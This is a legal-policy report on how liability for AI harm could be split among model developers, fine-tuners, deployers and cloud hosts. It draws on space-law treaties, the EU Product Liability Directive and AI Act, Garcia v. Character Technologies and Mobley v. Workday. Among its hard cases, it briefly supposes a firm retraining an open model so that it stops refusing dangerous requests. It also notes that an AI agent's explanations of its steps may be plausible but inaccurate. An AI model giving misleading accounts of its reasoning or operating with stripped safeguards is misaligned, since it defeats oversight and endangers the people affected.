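# Dividing liability for AI harm among developers, fine-tuners and deployers: what space law suggests

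## The question, the two bodies of law and a worked case

Liability for AI harm is the area of civil law that lets people who suffer injury or loss because of an AI system claim compensation from the companies behind it. There is little doubt about whom to sue if one company built, sold and ran the system. Often, though, one company trains a general model, a second trains it further for a particular trade, and a third deploys it. If the system then causes harm, a court has to decide which of them owes the victim money, how much each ultimately pays, and what the victim must prove to be compensated.

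Governments faced a similar problem with satellites in the 1960s. A satellite might belong to one country, ride on a second country's rocket and launch from a third country's territory. If it fell on a house in a fourth, governments needed a rule for who would pay. Under a 1972 treaty, each country involved in a launch is liable to the victim for the whole loss, and those countries then divide the cost among themselves. Whether such a rule would suit AI companies depends first on how they divide the work.

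### How one AI system passes through several hands

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI system into stages that different companies sometimes carry out. A developer collects and cleans a huge body of text, images or other data, then runs a training process on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, the weights, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Nobody writes that behaviour line by line, as a programmer would with ordinary software.

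A fine-tuner takes an existing model and trains it further for a narrower purpose. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model, so a small firm can fine-tune a large company's model. Someone must also build a usable system around the model, with an interface, filters that block harmful output, and tools through which the model can act, and the fine-tuner may do this too.

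The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system, such as a hospital, bank or warehouse operator. Its staff or customers are the users. "Deployer" has this meaning in the EU's 2024 AI Act and throughout this report. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, however, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use "deployer" for the company in the middle of the chain that adapts the model, and "user" for the organisation at the end.

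Reed and colleagues argue that no single company has complete information about the system. The table combines their account of who knows what with the stages that Bengio and colleagues describe.

| Party | What it does | What it controls | What it knows, and what it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the base model | The original training data, the base model, the terms on which others get it | Knows the model's limits and known failures, but not how others will use it |
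| Fine-tuner | Trains the model further for a narrower job, and may build the system around it | The extra training data, the added tools and filters | Knows the job it has in mind, but is often smaller and less technically able than the developer |
| Deployer | Puts the finished system to use | The site, the goals, the staff who oversee the system | Knows its own operation and what a failure there would do, but may never hear of weaknesses that others found earlier |
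| User | Works with the system day to day | The instructions | Sees what the system does, and little of why |

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk can reach the end of the chain without anyone mentioning it. A company may know of the risk and keep it quiet for commercial reasons. It may have created the risk without noticing. Or the risk may come from the way two companies' contributions interact, in which case it appears only when the system is operating, and neither company could have found it by checking only its own part.

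Autonomy makes this worse. The user of an AI agent sets a goal and the system works out the steps and acts on its own, so a deployer can give a sensible instruction and get a step it never imagined. Asking the system afterwards why it took that step is of limited help because, as Reed and colleagues point out, its explanation will be plausible but need not match how it reached the decision.

They conclude that a regulator who places every duty on one party makes that party responsible for things it can neither know nor control. Microsoft, which sells AI models and services, helped to fund the research, though the argument can be judged without regard to that. The argument concerns what a regulator may demand of a company before any harm occurs, not what a victim may collect afterwards. A legal system can still decide that a company should pay for something it could not have prevented.

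Three companies in a row is also a simplification. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 for links between organisations in the AI industry. They found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping those that rarely appeared. They started from 36 large model providers and could not see private deals, so the map is less complete at its edges. It shows a network in which one firm can hold several positions. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to others and runs its own chatbot. Cen and colleagues drew the map partly because of liability, since responsibility fragments when many organisations jointly build and deploy a system.

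### Four legal terms

Under fault liability, a party must pay only if the damage resulted from its failure to act as it should have. The most familiar form is negligence, which *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes as a failure to exercise reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading messages is at fault, but one who does so because the brakes failed without warning, a week after a proper service, probably is not.

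Strict liability is a duty to pay for damage one has caused, even if one was careful. It usually depends on a source of danger rather than on anyone's conduct. For example, a firm that blasts rock near houses may have to pay for cracked walls even if it followed every precaution. The victim must still show that the dangerous thing caused the damage and, in product law, must normally also show that the product was defective. The 1972 space treaty uses the word "absolute" for this kind of liability.

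Causation is the link between the damage and the conduct or thing for which the defendant is responsible. Courts commonly begin by asking whether the damage would have happened anyway. If it would, even a careless defendant owes nothing for it. Strict and fault liability both require causation, which is easy to establish when a rock lands on a car but much harder when a machine's decision resulted from two rounds of training at two companies.

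Joint and several liability means that each liable party owes the victim the whole loss. The victim may collect it from any of them, but only once. Suppose two builders are jointly and severally liable for a wall that collapses and does €100,000 of damage, and one of them goes bankrupt. The owner can collect the full €100,000 from the other. That builder then has a right of recourse, which is a claim against the bankrupt builder for its share, but the claim may be worth very little. The remaining wrongdoer, rather than the victim, therefore bears the risk that the other cannot pay.

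### The two space treaties

The Outer Space Treaty, the general charter of space law, opened for signature in January 1967 and came into force that October (United Nations, 2008). Two of its articles matter for liability. Article VI makes a State internationally responsible for its national activities in space, even when a private company carries them out, and requires the State to authorise and continuously supervise such companies. Article VII makes a State liable for damage that a space object does to another State or its people if the State launched the object, had it launched, or provided the territory or facility for the launch.

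Five years later States expanded Article VII into a separate treaty, the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), or Liability Convention. The aim stated in its preamble is prompt payment of "a full and equitable measure of compensation to victims". Liability is strict for damage on the ground and depends on fault for damage in orbit, and States that launch together are jointly and severally liable. States bring claims under the Convention against other States, so if a satellite damages a house, the owner's government presents the claim to a launching State through diplomatic channels. If a year of negotiation fails, either side can ask for a three-member claims commission.

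A State can have to answer for a private company's launch. In May 2023, for example, debris fell on western Uganda and damaged property, and Ugandan investigators later concluded that it most likely belonged to the American company SpaceX. Arnold Agaba, in McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties*, explains that Uganda could claim against the United States government, which could pay and then recover the money from SpaceX under its national rules. Uganda has not joined the Liability Convention, so it would have to rely on the Outer Space Treaty and general international law. Agaba knows of only one claim by one State against another for damage by a space object, which Canada made after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 crashed.

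### The Product Liability Directive

Europe's rules on harmful products are much more recent, and almost every part of them covers AI by name or by clear implication. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive written with physical goods in mind. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the new directive is meant to adapt product liability to the digital age and to an economy that reuses and repairs more of its goods. It settles an old argument by defining software as a product, and the only software it excludes is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity.

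Liability under the Directive is strict. The victim must prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals, not companies, can claim. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the loss of private data.

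The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December", but some summaries, including the Parliament's, still give the old date. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules.

Each Member State must pass its own act to implement an EU directive, in this case by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from late summer 2026, found that three of the 27 States had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had a draft, and seven were at an early stage without one (Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania). It found no public movement in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

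Germany has since finished as well. Its parliament passed the new act in October, and the act expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October, and the consultation closed on 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had not introduced a bill (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

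The delay matters to victims because a directive does not by itself bind private companies. In a State that has not yet written the Directive into its law, a victim has to sue under the old national act, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the act's wording allows. The delay should affect the timing of the rules more than their content, since States may not make them stricter or looser except where the Directive permits it.

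### Why compare AI with space

Satellites and AI systems leave their victims in a similar position, though they have little in common as machines. Several parties are involved in making or operating one hazardous object, and the person it injures did not help make it and could not see how it was made. Someone whose house is hit by a falling rocket stage cannot inspect the rocket's design records. Someone harmed by an AI system can find out little more. Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and test most advanced models, partly because companies keep the details as trade secrets.

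Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that opaque systems with many contributors put claimants at a lasting disadvantage in proving their claims, because liability law developed around stable technologies and traceable chains of cause. For example, suppose a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical advice chatbot on an American company's open model, and the chatbot gives out false health information. The local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American company's is unsettled. To find better rules, Tran looks at other fields that have had to compensate strangers for large or cross-border harms, namely nuclear power, vaccines, financial crises and environmental damage. Space law is another such field, and it also deals directly with cases where several parties are behind one object. Nuclear law largely avoids that problem by sending all claims to the operator of the plant.

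The comparison has weak points. The parties to the space treaties are States, which rarely go bankrupt and deal with one another through diplomats, whereas AI companies can fail, merge or move, and their victims go to court. Most AI systems are also far less dangerous than a rocket, so a rule that makes sense for launches might be too harsh for a spelling checker. The Liability Convention is carefully designed, but it has had only one claim in more than fifty years, so there is almost no record of how it works in practice.

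### The chemical warehouse

This report applies both bodies of law to an invented case. Developer A trains a general-purpose AI model. Fine-tuner B trains it further on handling and storing chemicals, and sells the result as a system that runs chemical warehouses. Deployer C buys the system and uses it in its own warehouse, which is near a residential street in an EU State that has adopted the Directive. All of this happens in 2027, so the new rules apply.

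One night the system mixes two substances that must never come into contact. People in the neighbouring houses suffer injuries and damage to their homes worth €6 million. D, a business client that keeps goods in C's warehouse, loses stock worth €4 million, bringing the total to €10 million.

Nobody told the system to combine the two substances, and at first nobody knows why it did. The cause may lie in A's base model, perhaps in something false that it picked up in training, in B's additional training data, or in the way C set up the site and described its stock to the system. It may also be a combination of these, with A's model and B's additions each working well enough until C's warehouse brought them together. A, B and C each hold records relevant to one of these explanations, but none holds all the records. The neighbours hold no records and had never dealt with A, B or C. D had a storage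 contract with C and could have asked about the system before moving its goods in.

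## Who counts as a responsible party

The warehouse's neighbours need to know whom they can claim money from. Lawmakers can define the responsible parties by role, which includes everyone who did a certain thing regardless of what they knew or controlled, or by who had control of the danger. Space law uses role, EU product law mixes role and control, and American courts are deciding case by case who counts as a responsible party for AI harm.

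### Four ways to become a launching State

Article I of the United Nations convention defines a "launching State" as one that launches a space object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The Outer Space Treaty had already made these States liable. Any one of the four roles is enough, and a State still qualifies no matter how many others do. Attempted launches also count, so a rocket that explodes on the way to orbit still has launching States.

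In *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before*, Perry (2025) gives the example of a satellite that Germany and France build and launch from Kazakhstan. All three are launching States. Kazakhstan qualifies because the launch takes place from its territory, and Article V makes it a participant in a joint launch, like the other two. Germany and France qualify because they launched the satellite or had it launched. Their having built it is irrelevant, since building is not one of the four ways to become a launching State. The victim may claim against any of the three.

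The launching States are fixed at launch, and Perry notes that transferring the object to another State or company does not change them. If Germany and France sold their satellite to an operator in a fourth country and it fell on a house ten years later, the claim would still go to one of the original three launching States, and the buyer's government would owe nothing under the Convention. Governments protect themselves through national law. Austria and Denmark, for example, require permission before an operator transfers a space object, and Denmark can make the new owner promise to cover whatever the State has to pay.

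Under Article I, a space object also includes its component parts, its launch vehicle and the launch vehicle's parts. Someone hit by an empty fuel tank therefore does not have to show that the tank is a satellite. Perry reports that, on broad readings, small fragments of debris also count, and so probably does cargo that was not designed to move independently in space.

This rule expands what counts as a space object but does not add any responsible parties. A State does not become a launching State just because its industry made a faulty valve for the rocket. Most companies in an AI supply chain resemble the valve maker more than the launching State.

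The definition fits less well when an object is assembled in orbit. Different States launched the modules of the International Space Station over several years, while Article V concerns States that jointly launch a single object. If the station fell, the wording would allow a claimant to treat it as one object with many launching States or as a group of objects, each with its own launching States. An AI system that combines several companies' models, released at different times, would raise the same difficulty.

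### Launch hosts and hijacked satellites

A rule based on role will cover parties that had little control over what happened. Kazakhstan may have nothing to do with the German and French satellite after lift-off. Li (2025) finds it unfair in *Autonomizing Outer Space* that a State might have to answer for an AI-driven satellite's decisions only because it provided the launch facilities.

There is still a decent case for holding the host State liable. It agreed to the launch and could have refused, asked for safety documents, or demanded a promise of repayment. It is also easy to identify, because the launch site is known even when the satellite's ownership is obscure. These are good reasons to let the victim claim against the host State, but weaker reasons to make it bear the final cost.

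Perry reads the Convention as holding the launching State liable even if attackers break into a satellite's control system and steer the satellite onto a city. The main excuse in Article VI is that the claimant's own side acted with gross negligence or meant to cause the damage, which would not help the launching State here. Under the law of the sea, by contrast, a State that captures a ship becomes responsible for it, and a government is not responsible for what pirates do with a vessel they have stolen from it.

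Perry accepts the space rule as a way to compensate victims, since governments have the money. But he objects that it unfairly burdens a State that did nothing wrong, while those who did the harm escape liability and so have less reason to hold back. The rule does give governments a useful incentive to make operators secure their satellites, because governments must pay for damage caused by hijacked satellites.

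A claims commission could try to spare the innocent launching State, because Article XII requires it to set compensation by principles of justice and equity, but the victims would then get nothing. An amendment would protect them better if it kept the launching State liable to them and let it recover the money from whichever State was behind the attack. That would help the launching State only if someone could identify the attacker, and amendments need the agreement of most parties to the treaty.

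Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the maker of an AI system is liable only if the system was defective, but that liability is not reduced if an outsider's act also contributed to the damage. Poor security can make a system defective, so the maker of a warehouse system that an intruder could easily take over is likely to be liable. The maker is probably not liable if the intruder defeated security that met every reasonable expectation.

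### Li's proposal to add whoever controls the AI

Li thinks the list of launching States is too short for satellites that steer themselves. If one country launches a satellite whose navigation AI comes from a company in another, and the AI causes a collision, the launching State may argue that it did nothing wrong because the AI made the decision. The AI company is not a State, and its home State is not a launching State because Article I covers procuring the launch of the whole object, not supplying its AI. A claimant could rely instead on the home State's responsibility for its companies under the Outer Space Treaty, but that treaty has no procedure for claims and no detailed rules on compensation.

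Under the current Convention, this gap exists only for damage in orbit. Liability for damage on the ground is strict, so the launching State cannot avoid it by blaming the AI.

Li would widen the definition of a launching State, first to States that procure or control the AI running a space object, and then to private companies that do the same. Some lawyers hold that a treaty should not place liability directly on companies. Li replies that this is becoming a minority view, and points to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which forbids both States and companies to claim parts of the deep seabed. Others may find it unnatural to call a company a launching State. He answers that companies now develop, fund and carry out many space missions, so leaving them out would let those with the most influence over a mission escape responsibility.

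The seabed example is weak because a ban on claiming territory is very different from a duty to compensate strangers. The nuclear treaties' rule on plant operators would have been a better precedent.

The word "control" poses a more serious difficulty. The four existing ways to qualify depend on facts that outsiders can usually check, such as where the rocket took off and who ordered the launch. It is much harder for outsiders to tell who controls an AI system. It might be the company that trained the model, the one that retrained it for navigation, or the operator that sent it new instructions. A victim would have to investigate the supply chain just to find out whom to claim against.

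### Manufacturers, component makers and modifiers

In the European Union, Article 8 of the Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable. Manufacturers include companies that develop a product, have someone else design or make it, or develop it for their own use. They also include companies that present themselves as the maker by putting their name or trademark on a product. DataGuidance's *EU* cites Recital 13, under which developers of software, including AI systems, should count as manufacturers.

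The maker of a defective component is also liable, provided the component made the whole product defective and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. A component can be intangible, so a base model can be one. The manufacturer of the finished product remains liable even if the defect came entirely from the component. The component maker has a defence if the defect is due to the finished product's design or to instructions from that product's manufacturer.

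Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as its manufacturer. If product safety rules set a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the risk. The modifier is not liable if the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect.

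In the warehouse case, A made a component. B sells the finished system and is its manufacturer, whether or not its fine-tuning was substantial. C is not on the list because it only used the product. The neighbours may still sue C under ordinary national law, which the Directive leaves in place.

Copying the space rule literally would give almost the opposite result. If switching on the system counts as the launch, then C is the launching party, while A and B supplied parts. The cloud host, whose computers run the system, would also count as a responsible party because it provided the facility. The table compares the rules.

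| Party | Article I of the Liability Convention, copied literally | Li's wider definition | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Off the list, as supplier of a part | On it if A still controls the AI | On it if the base model was defective and made the system so |
| B, fine-tuner | Off the list, as supplier of a part | On it if B still controls the AI | On it, as manufacturer |
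| C, deployer | On it, as the party that launched | On it, as the party that launched | Off it, unless C substantially modified the system |
| Cloud host | On it, as lender of the facility | On it, as lender of the facility | On it only if the hosting was itself a defective part of the product |

The comparison depends on what counts as the launch. If the launch is B's first sale of the system, B is the launching party and C might count as the party that procured the launch. A would still not count as a responsible party, whether or not C does.

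The two laws also treat time differently. A launching State's position cannot change after launch, which suits a satellite better than software that its maker keeps updating. Under the Directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. That defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of a safety update, and the manufacturer still had control over it. If B can still update the software in C's warehouse, B remains responsible for its updates and for any failure to send safety fixes.

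### The AI Act and the one-third rule

The EU's AI Act has its own list of responsible parties. The Act requires companies to test, document and report on AI systems before anything goes wrong, but does not itself give victims a claim for damages. Its main duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

Under Article 25 of the Act, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 thus replaces one responsible company with another,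 whereas the Convention and the Directive add responsible parties and keep the existing ones.

Article 25 applies only to high-risk uses. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include CV-sorting software and safety components in critical infrastructure such as transport. A private chemical warehouse is not obviously a high-risk use, so the article might not apply to A, B or C.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many different systems. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that alters such a model becomes a provider in its own right only if the alteration takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that means more than 3.3 × 10^24 operations of further training. This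 is over thirty times the 10^23 operations at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A company that passes the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

The fraction is a rule of thumb. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the danger it could pose on a large scale. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fallback thresholds for a company that cannot know or estimate how much computing power the original took. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

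The Commission's FAQ still gave the one-third figure in April 2026, but guidance has kept changing. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports new guidance on general-purpose models and an amending regulation that has applied since 27 July. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a further Commission FAQ under which obligations may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the result. A fine-tuner should therefore not treat one third as a safe limit. Mistakes also have more serious consequences since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

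None of this decides who must compensate a victim. The Commission states that its guidelines apply only to the AI Act. A fine-tuner that uses a thousandth of the computing power used to train the original model can be far below the threshold for counting as a model provider and still be a manufacturer under the Directive. Treating it as a manufacturer seems right, because a small amount of extra training can make a safe model dangerous.

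### American and Indian law

American courts have had to fit companies at the top of the AI supply chain into older legal categories. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* began after a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide following months of conversation with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother sued both the app's developer and Google, where the developer's founders had worked on the underlying technology.

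In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to go ahead. She treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design, and found that the mother had alleged enough to pursue Google as the maker of a component part and for aiding and abetting. American law generally holds a component supplier liable if the part is defective, or if the supplier played a substantial role in building it into the finished product. Contributing technology to another company's chatbot can therefore be enough to keep a company in the case.

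The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In January 2026 the families in this and several similar cases reached a settlement in principle with Character.AI and Google, so no jury decided whether Google was a component maker. Other courts are free to disagree with the judge.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated by race, age and disability. He had applied without success to many employers that used it. American discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was their supplier. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the July 2024 order that let Mobley argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The court reasoned that, on Mobley's account, employers had handed part of the hiring decision over to the software. It rejected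 his alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency.

In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, potentially a very large group, without deciding whether the software discriminated. The agency argument works where a statute places duties on one role and the supplier takes over part of that role. It would help the warehouse's neighbours little, because B made a product for C and did not make decisions about people on C's behalf.

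The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would set federal definitions of AI developers and deployers. It defines a "developer" as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates one. A deployer that substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it could be liable as a developer. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

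India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 makes manufacturers, sellers and service providers liable, but no cases have tested how these broad categories apply to AI. In *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) suggest that model developers, and perhaps suppliers of training data, could be manufacturers, while fine-tuners could be sellers and deployers service providers. They point out, however, that the Act's categories assume separate roles, while the roles in AI overlap. The Act also does not cover services provided free of charge, which may exclude many chatbots.

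### Four hard cases

The categories come under most strain when a company changes very little, or has no contact with whoever suffers the harm.

Suppose a small firm briefly retrains an open model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The firm uses far less than a third of the original computing power, so it is probably not a model provider under the AI Act's rule of thumb, although a real increase in systemic risk could still make it one. Under the Directive, the firm is a manufacturer if it sells the retrained model under its own name.

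If the firm merely passes on a modified version of someone else's product, the two conditions for a substantial modification apply. The first is that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee the change. Developers of open models know that people remove safeguards, and a careful developer will record this as a risk. On a literal reading, a more thorough assessment by the developer therefore weakens the case against the firm that removed the safeguards. A court would probably avoid this result by counting a change as "foreseen" only if the developer had planned for it and made it safe.

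The original developer may still be liable. It can argue that the defect arose after it released the model, but a victim could reply that a model whose safeguards anyone can remove in an afternoon was never as safe as people were entitled to expect.

Some companies do no training and only write a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The one-third rule cannot cover such a company, because writing instructions uses no training compute. But under Article 25, the company becomes the provider if it instructs a general chatbot to rank job applicants, because it has turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Under the Directive, the company is a manufacturer if it sells the chatbot under its own brand.

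A paragraph of text can determine what the system does, which is what matters to the person harmed. That justifies this treatment of the paragraph's writer, even if it may look harsh. But a deployer that only describes its own premises to the system, as C did with its stock, is using the product as its maker intended, and that should not turn it into a manufacturer.

The third case is a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and has no contact with its users. Lack of contact is not a defence under the Directive. A company that gives software away in the course of its business still places it on the market, and if another manufacturer later builds the model into its own product, the developer counts as a component maker. The Directive's exception for non-commercial open-source software protects a volunteer who shares a model, but not a company that puts the volunteer's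 model into a commercial product.

The AI Act also treats open models more leniently. According to the European Commission, providers may skip some of the paperwork if the licence is truly free and open and the weights are public, unless the model poses systemic risk.

An open-weight developer resembles a launching State that has sold its satellite. Neither can take back what it handed over, and the State remains liable. But the State consented to one launch of one object, while thousands of people unknown to the developer may modify its model. Holding the developer liable for a defect that was already in the weights seems fair, because it could have tested for it. Holding it liable for whatever others add later is harder to justify. The Directive broadly draws the same line, though it is less clear whether a licence that allows anyone to modify the weights counts as consent, which could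 bring later changes within the developer's control.

The last case is the cloud host, the counterpart of the State that lends its launch site. If AI law copied Article I, a company that rented out the computers on which the warehouse system ran would owe the neighbours the full €6 million. Under the Directive, a digital service counts as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, and hosting may well fit that description. But the host is liable only if its own service was defective and made the product defective, for example if an outage disabled the system that kept the two chemicals apart. A host whose computers correctly ran B's faulty software would owe nothing.

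The argument for copying the launch-site rule is that hosts are easy to find, usually rich, and able to turn customers away. But a launch is a rare, public event that the host State approves individually. A cloud company runs huge numbers of programs, and it often has no right to look inside them. If it were liable for any harm they caused, it would either start inspecting its customers' work or refuse anything that looked risky.

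Reed and colleagues note that the major cloud companies, besides renting out machines, supply ready-made AI capabilities that other organisations build into their own products. A cloud company that chooses a model, offers it under its own name and controls its updates is doing more than providing the equivalent of a launch site. It meets the Directive's ordinary definition of a manufacturer, so no special rule is needed to cover it.

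## Strict liability on the ground, fault liability in orbit

After a victim's government identifies the States that launched an object, the United Nations convention determines what it must prove against them. The convention has two rules, and which one applies depends on what the object hits.

### Articles II and III

Article II makes a launching State "absolutely liable" for damage its space object causes on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight. The rule presumably covers aircraft because their passengers, like people on the ground, have no part in the launch.

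Article III covers damage away from the Earth's surface to another launching State's space object, or to people or property on board it. The launching State is liable only if the damage is due to its own fault or that of persons for whom it is responsible. Perry adopts a reading in which those persons include a State's ordinary nationals as well as its officials. The Convention does not define fault.

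Which rule applies depends on what is damaged and where, not on whether the damage occurs in space. If a spent rocket stage hits an airliner in flight, liability is strict. If it hits another country's rocket climbing through the same air, the claimant must prove fault, because a rocket is a space object. If it hits a satellite still in its factory, liability is strict under Article II, because the satellite is on the ground.

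Under Article IV, the standard of liability depends on where the damage occurs, even when the accident began in orbit. If two States' satellites collide and the wreckage lands on a house in a third country, both States are strictly liable to that country. If the wreckage instead destroys the third country's satellite in orbit, that country must show fault.

Article III also covers people only when they are on board a space object. On a literal reading, neither Article II nor Article III applies if a fragment hits an astronaut on a spacewalk. Her government would have to rely on Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty. Pedrazzi (2008) notes in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* that Article VII does not explicitly require fault but also leaves the basis of liability unclear.

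Both rules cover only death, injury, other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. Perry concludes that the Convention does not cover purely economic loss. An airline that cancels flights because debris might fall would therefore get nothing for its lost fares. Pedrazzi writes that it is still unsettled whether harm from a space object's radio signals would count, or only harm from physical impact or contamination.

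### The defence and the people left out

Perry points out that liability under Article II is strict rather than literally absolute, because Article VI provides a defence for gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side. The launching State must prove such conduct, and escapes liability only to the extent that the conduct caused the damage. If a man ignored official warnings, cut open a fallen fuel tank and poisoned himself, his government's claim might shrink or fail. Ordinary carelessness would not affect the claim, and Article VI does not excuse damage caused by storms or faulty parts.

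The launching State loses even this defence if its own activities caused the damage and broke international law, including the UN Charter and the Outer Space Treaty. For example, a State that put a nuclear weapon into orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids, could not reduce the compensation it owed for the resulting damage by showing that the claimant was reckless.

Article VII excludes two groups from the Convention altogether: the launching State's own nationals, and foreigners who take part in operating the object at any stage between launch and descent or who are near a planned launch or recovery area at that State's invitation. Li suggests that the first group is excluded because harm to a State's own nationals is an internal matter, and the second because they have accepted the risk.

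Acceptance of risk cannot explain why nationals are excluded, since most of them have nothing to do with the launch. In 2024 a family in Florida sought compensation from NASA after a device jettisoned from the International Space Station hit their house. American law requires such claimants to prove negligence or other wrongdoing by the federal government, and it bars claims over decisions within an official's discretion. If the device had hit a house in Mexico, the Mexican government could have relied on Article II. Perry concludes that Americans are worse off than foreigners in this respect.

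Domestic law sometimes closes the gap when a private company causes the damage. Britain and Denmark, for example, make private operators strictly liable for damage on the ground or in the air. For damage in orbit, a launching State's national may have no claim under international or domestic law, which Perry calls a serious gap.

Joint launches widen the exclusion because, as Li warns, the victim's own State may be one of the launching States. If the satellite that Germany and France launched from Kazakhstan fell on a house in Lyon, France could hardly claim against itself, and Kazakhstan might argue that the Convention did not protect French nationals at all.

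### Cosmos 954

The only claim so far was Canada's, over Cosmos 954, a military satellite carrying a nuclear reactor that the Soviet Union launched on 18 September 1977. Schwartz and Berlin (1982) report in *After the Fall* that the satellite was behaving abnormally within weeks. It came down over Canada on 24 January 1978 and broke up, scattering radioactive debris across parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan.

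In its Statement of Claim, included in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA, Canada complained that the Soviet Union gave no warning of the satellite's fall. Later on the day it fell, the Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on re-entry and that any pollution would be slight and local. However, all but two of the fragments Canada recovered were radioactive, some lethally. When the Soviet Union offered to send specialists, Canada replied that it urgently needed answers about the satellite, some of which it received only in March and May.

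The search and clean-up lasted until mid-October 1978 and cost nearly C$14 million. On 23 January 1979, just inside the Convention's one-year limit, Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. It left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, as well as interest and the cost of American help, which Schwartz and Berlin put at about three million dollars.

Canada relied mainly on Article II. It argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use. It said its clean-up costs were recoverable because the Convention is meant to restore victims to the condition they would otherwise have been in, and because international law required Canada to limit the damage. It also cited the Outer Space Treaty.

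Canada's remaining arguments did not depend on either treaty. It maintained that the satellite's intrusion had violated Canadian sovereignty, and that strict liability for highly dangerous activities had become a general principle of international law.

Scholars have questioned several of these arguments. Pedrazzi observes that the satellite had not damaged people or property in the strict sense. Perry thinks the clean-up bill may have been a purely economic loss, which the Convention does not cover, though one could also treat it as the cost of repairing land that nobody owned. Schwartz and Berlin consider the claim for trespass alone extremely weak, and incompatible with the Convention in any case.

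No tribunal ruled on these points. The Soviet Union had already admitted that the debris came from its satellite. After three negotiating sessions in 1980, the two governments signed a protocol on 2 April 1981 under which the Soviet Union paid C$3 million "in full and final settlement". The published text (Government of Canada, 1981) has three short articles and mentions neither the Convention nor liability. Canada received just under half of what it had claimed and about a fifth of what the operation had cost.

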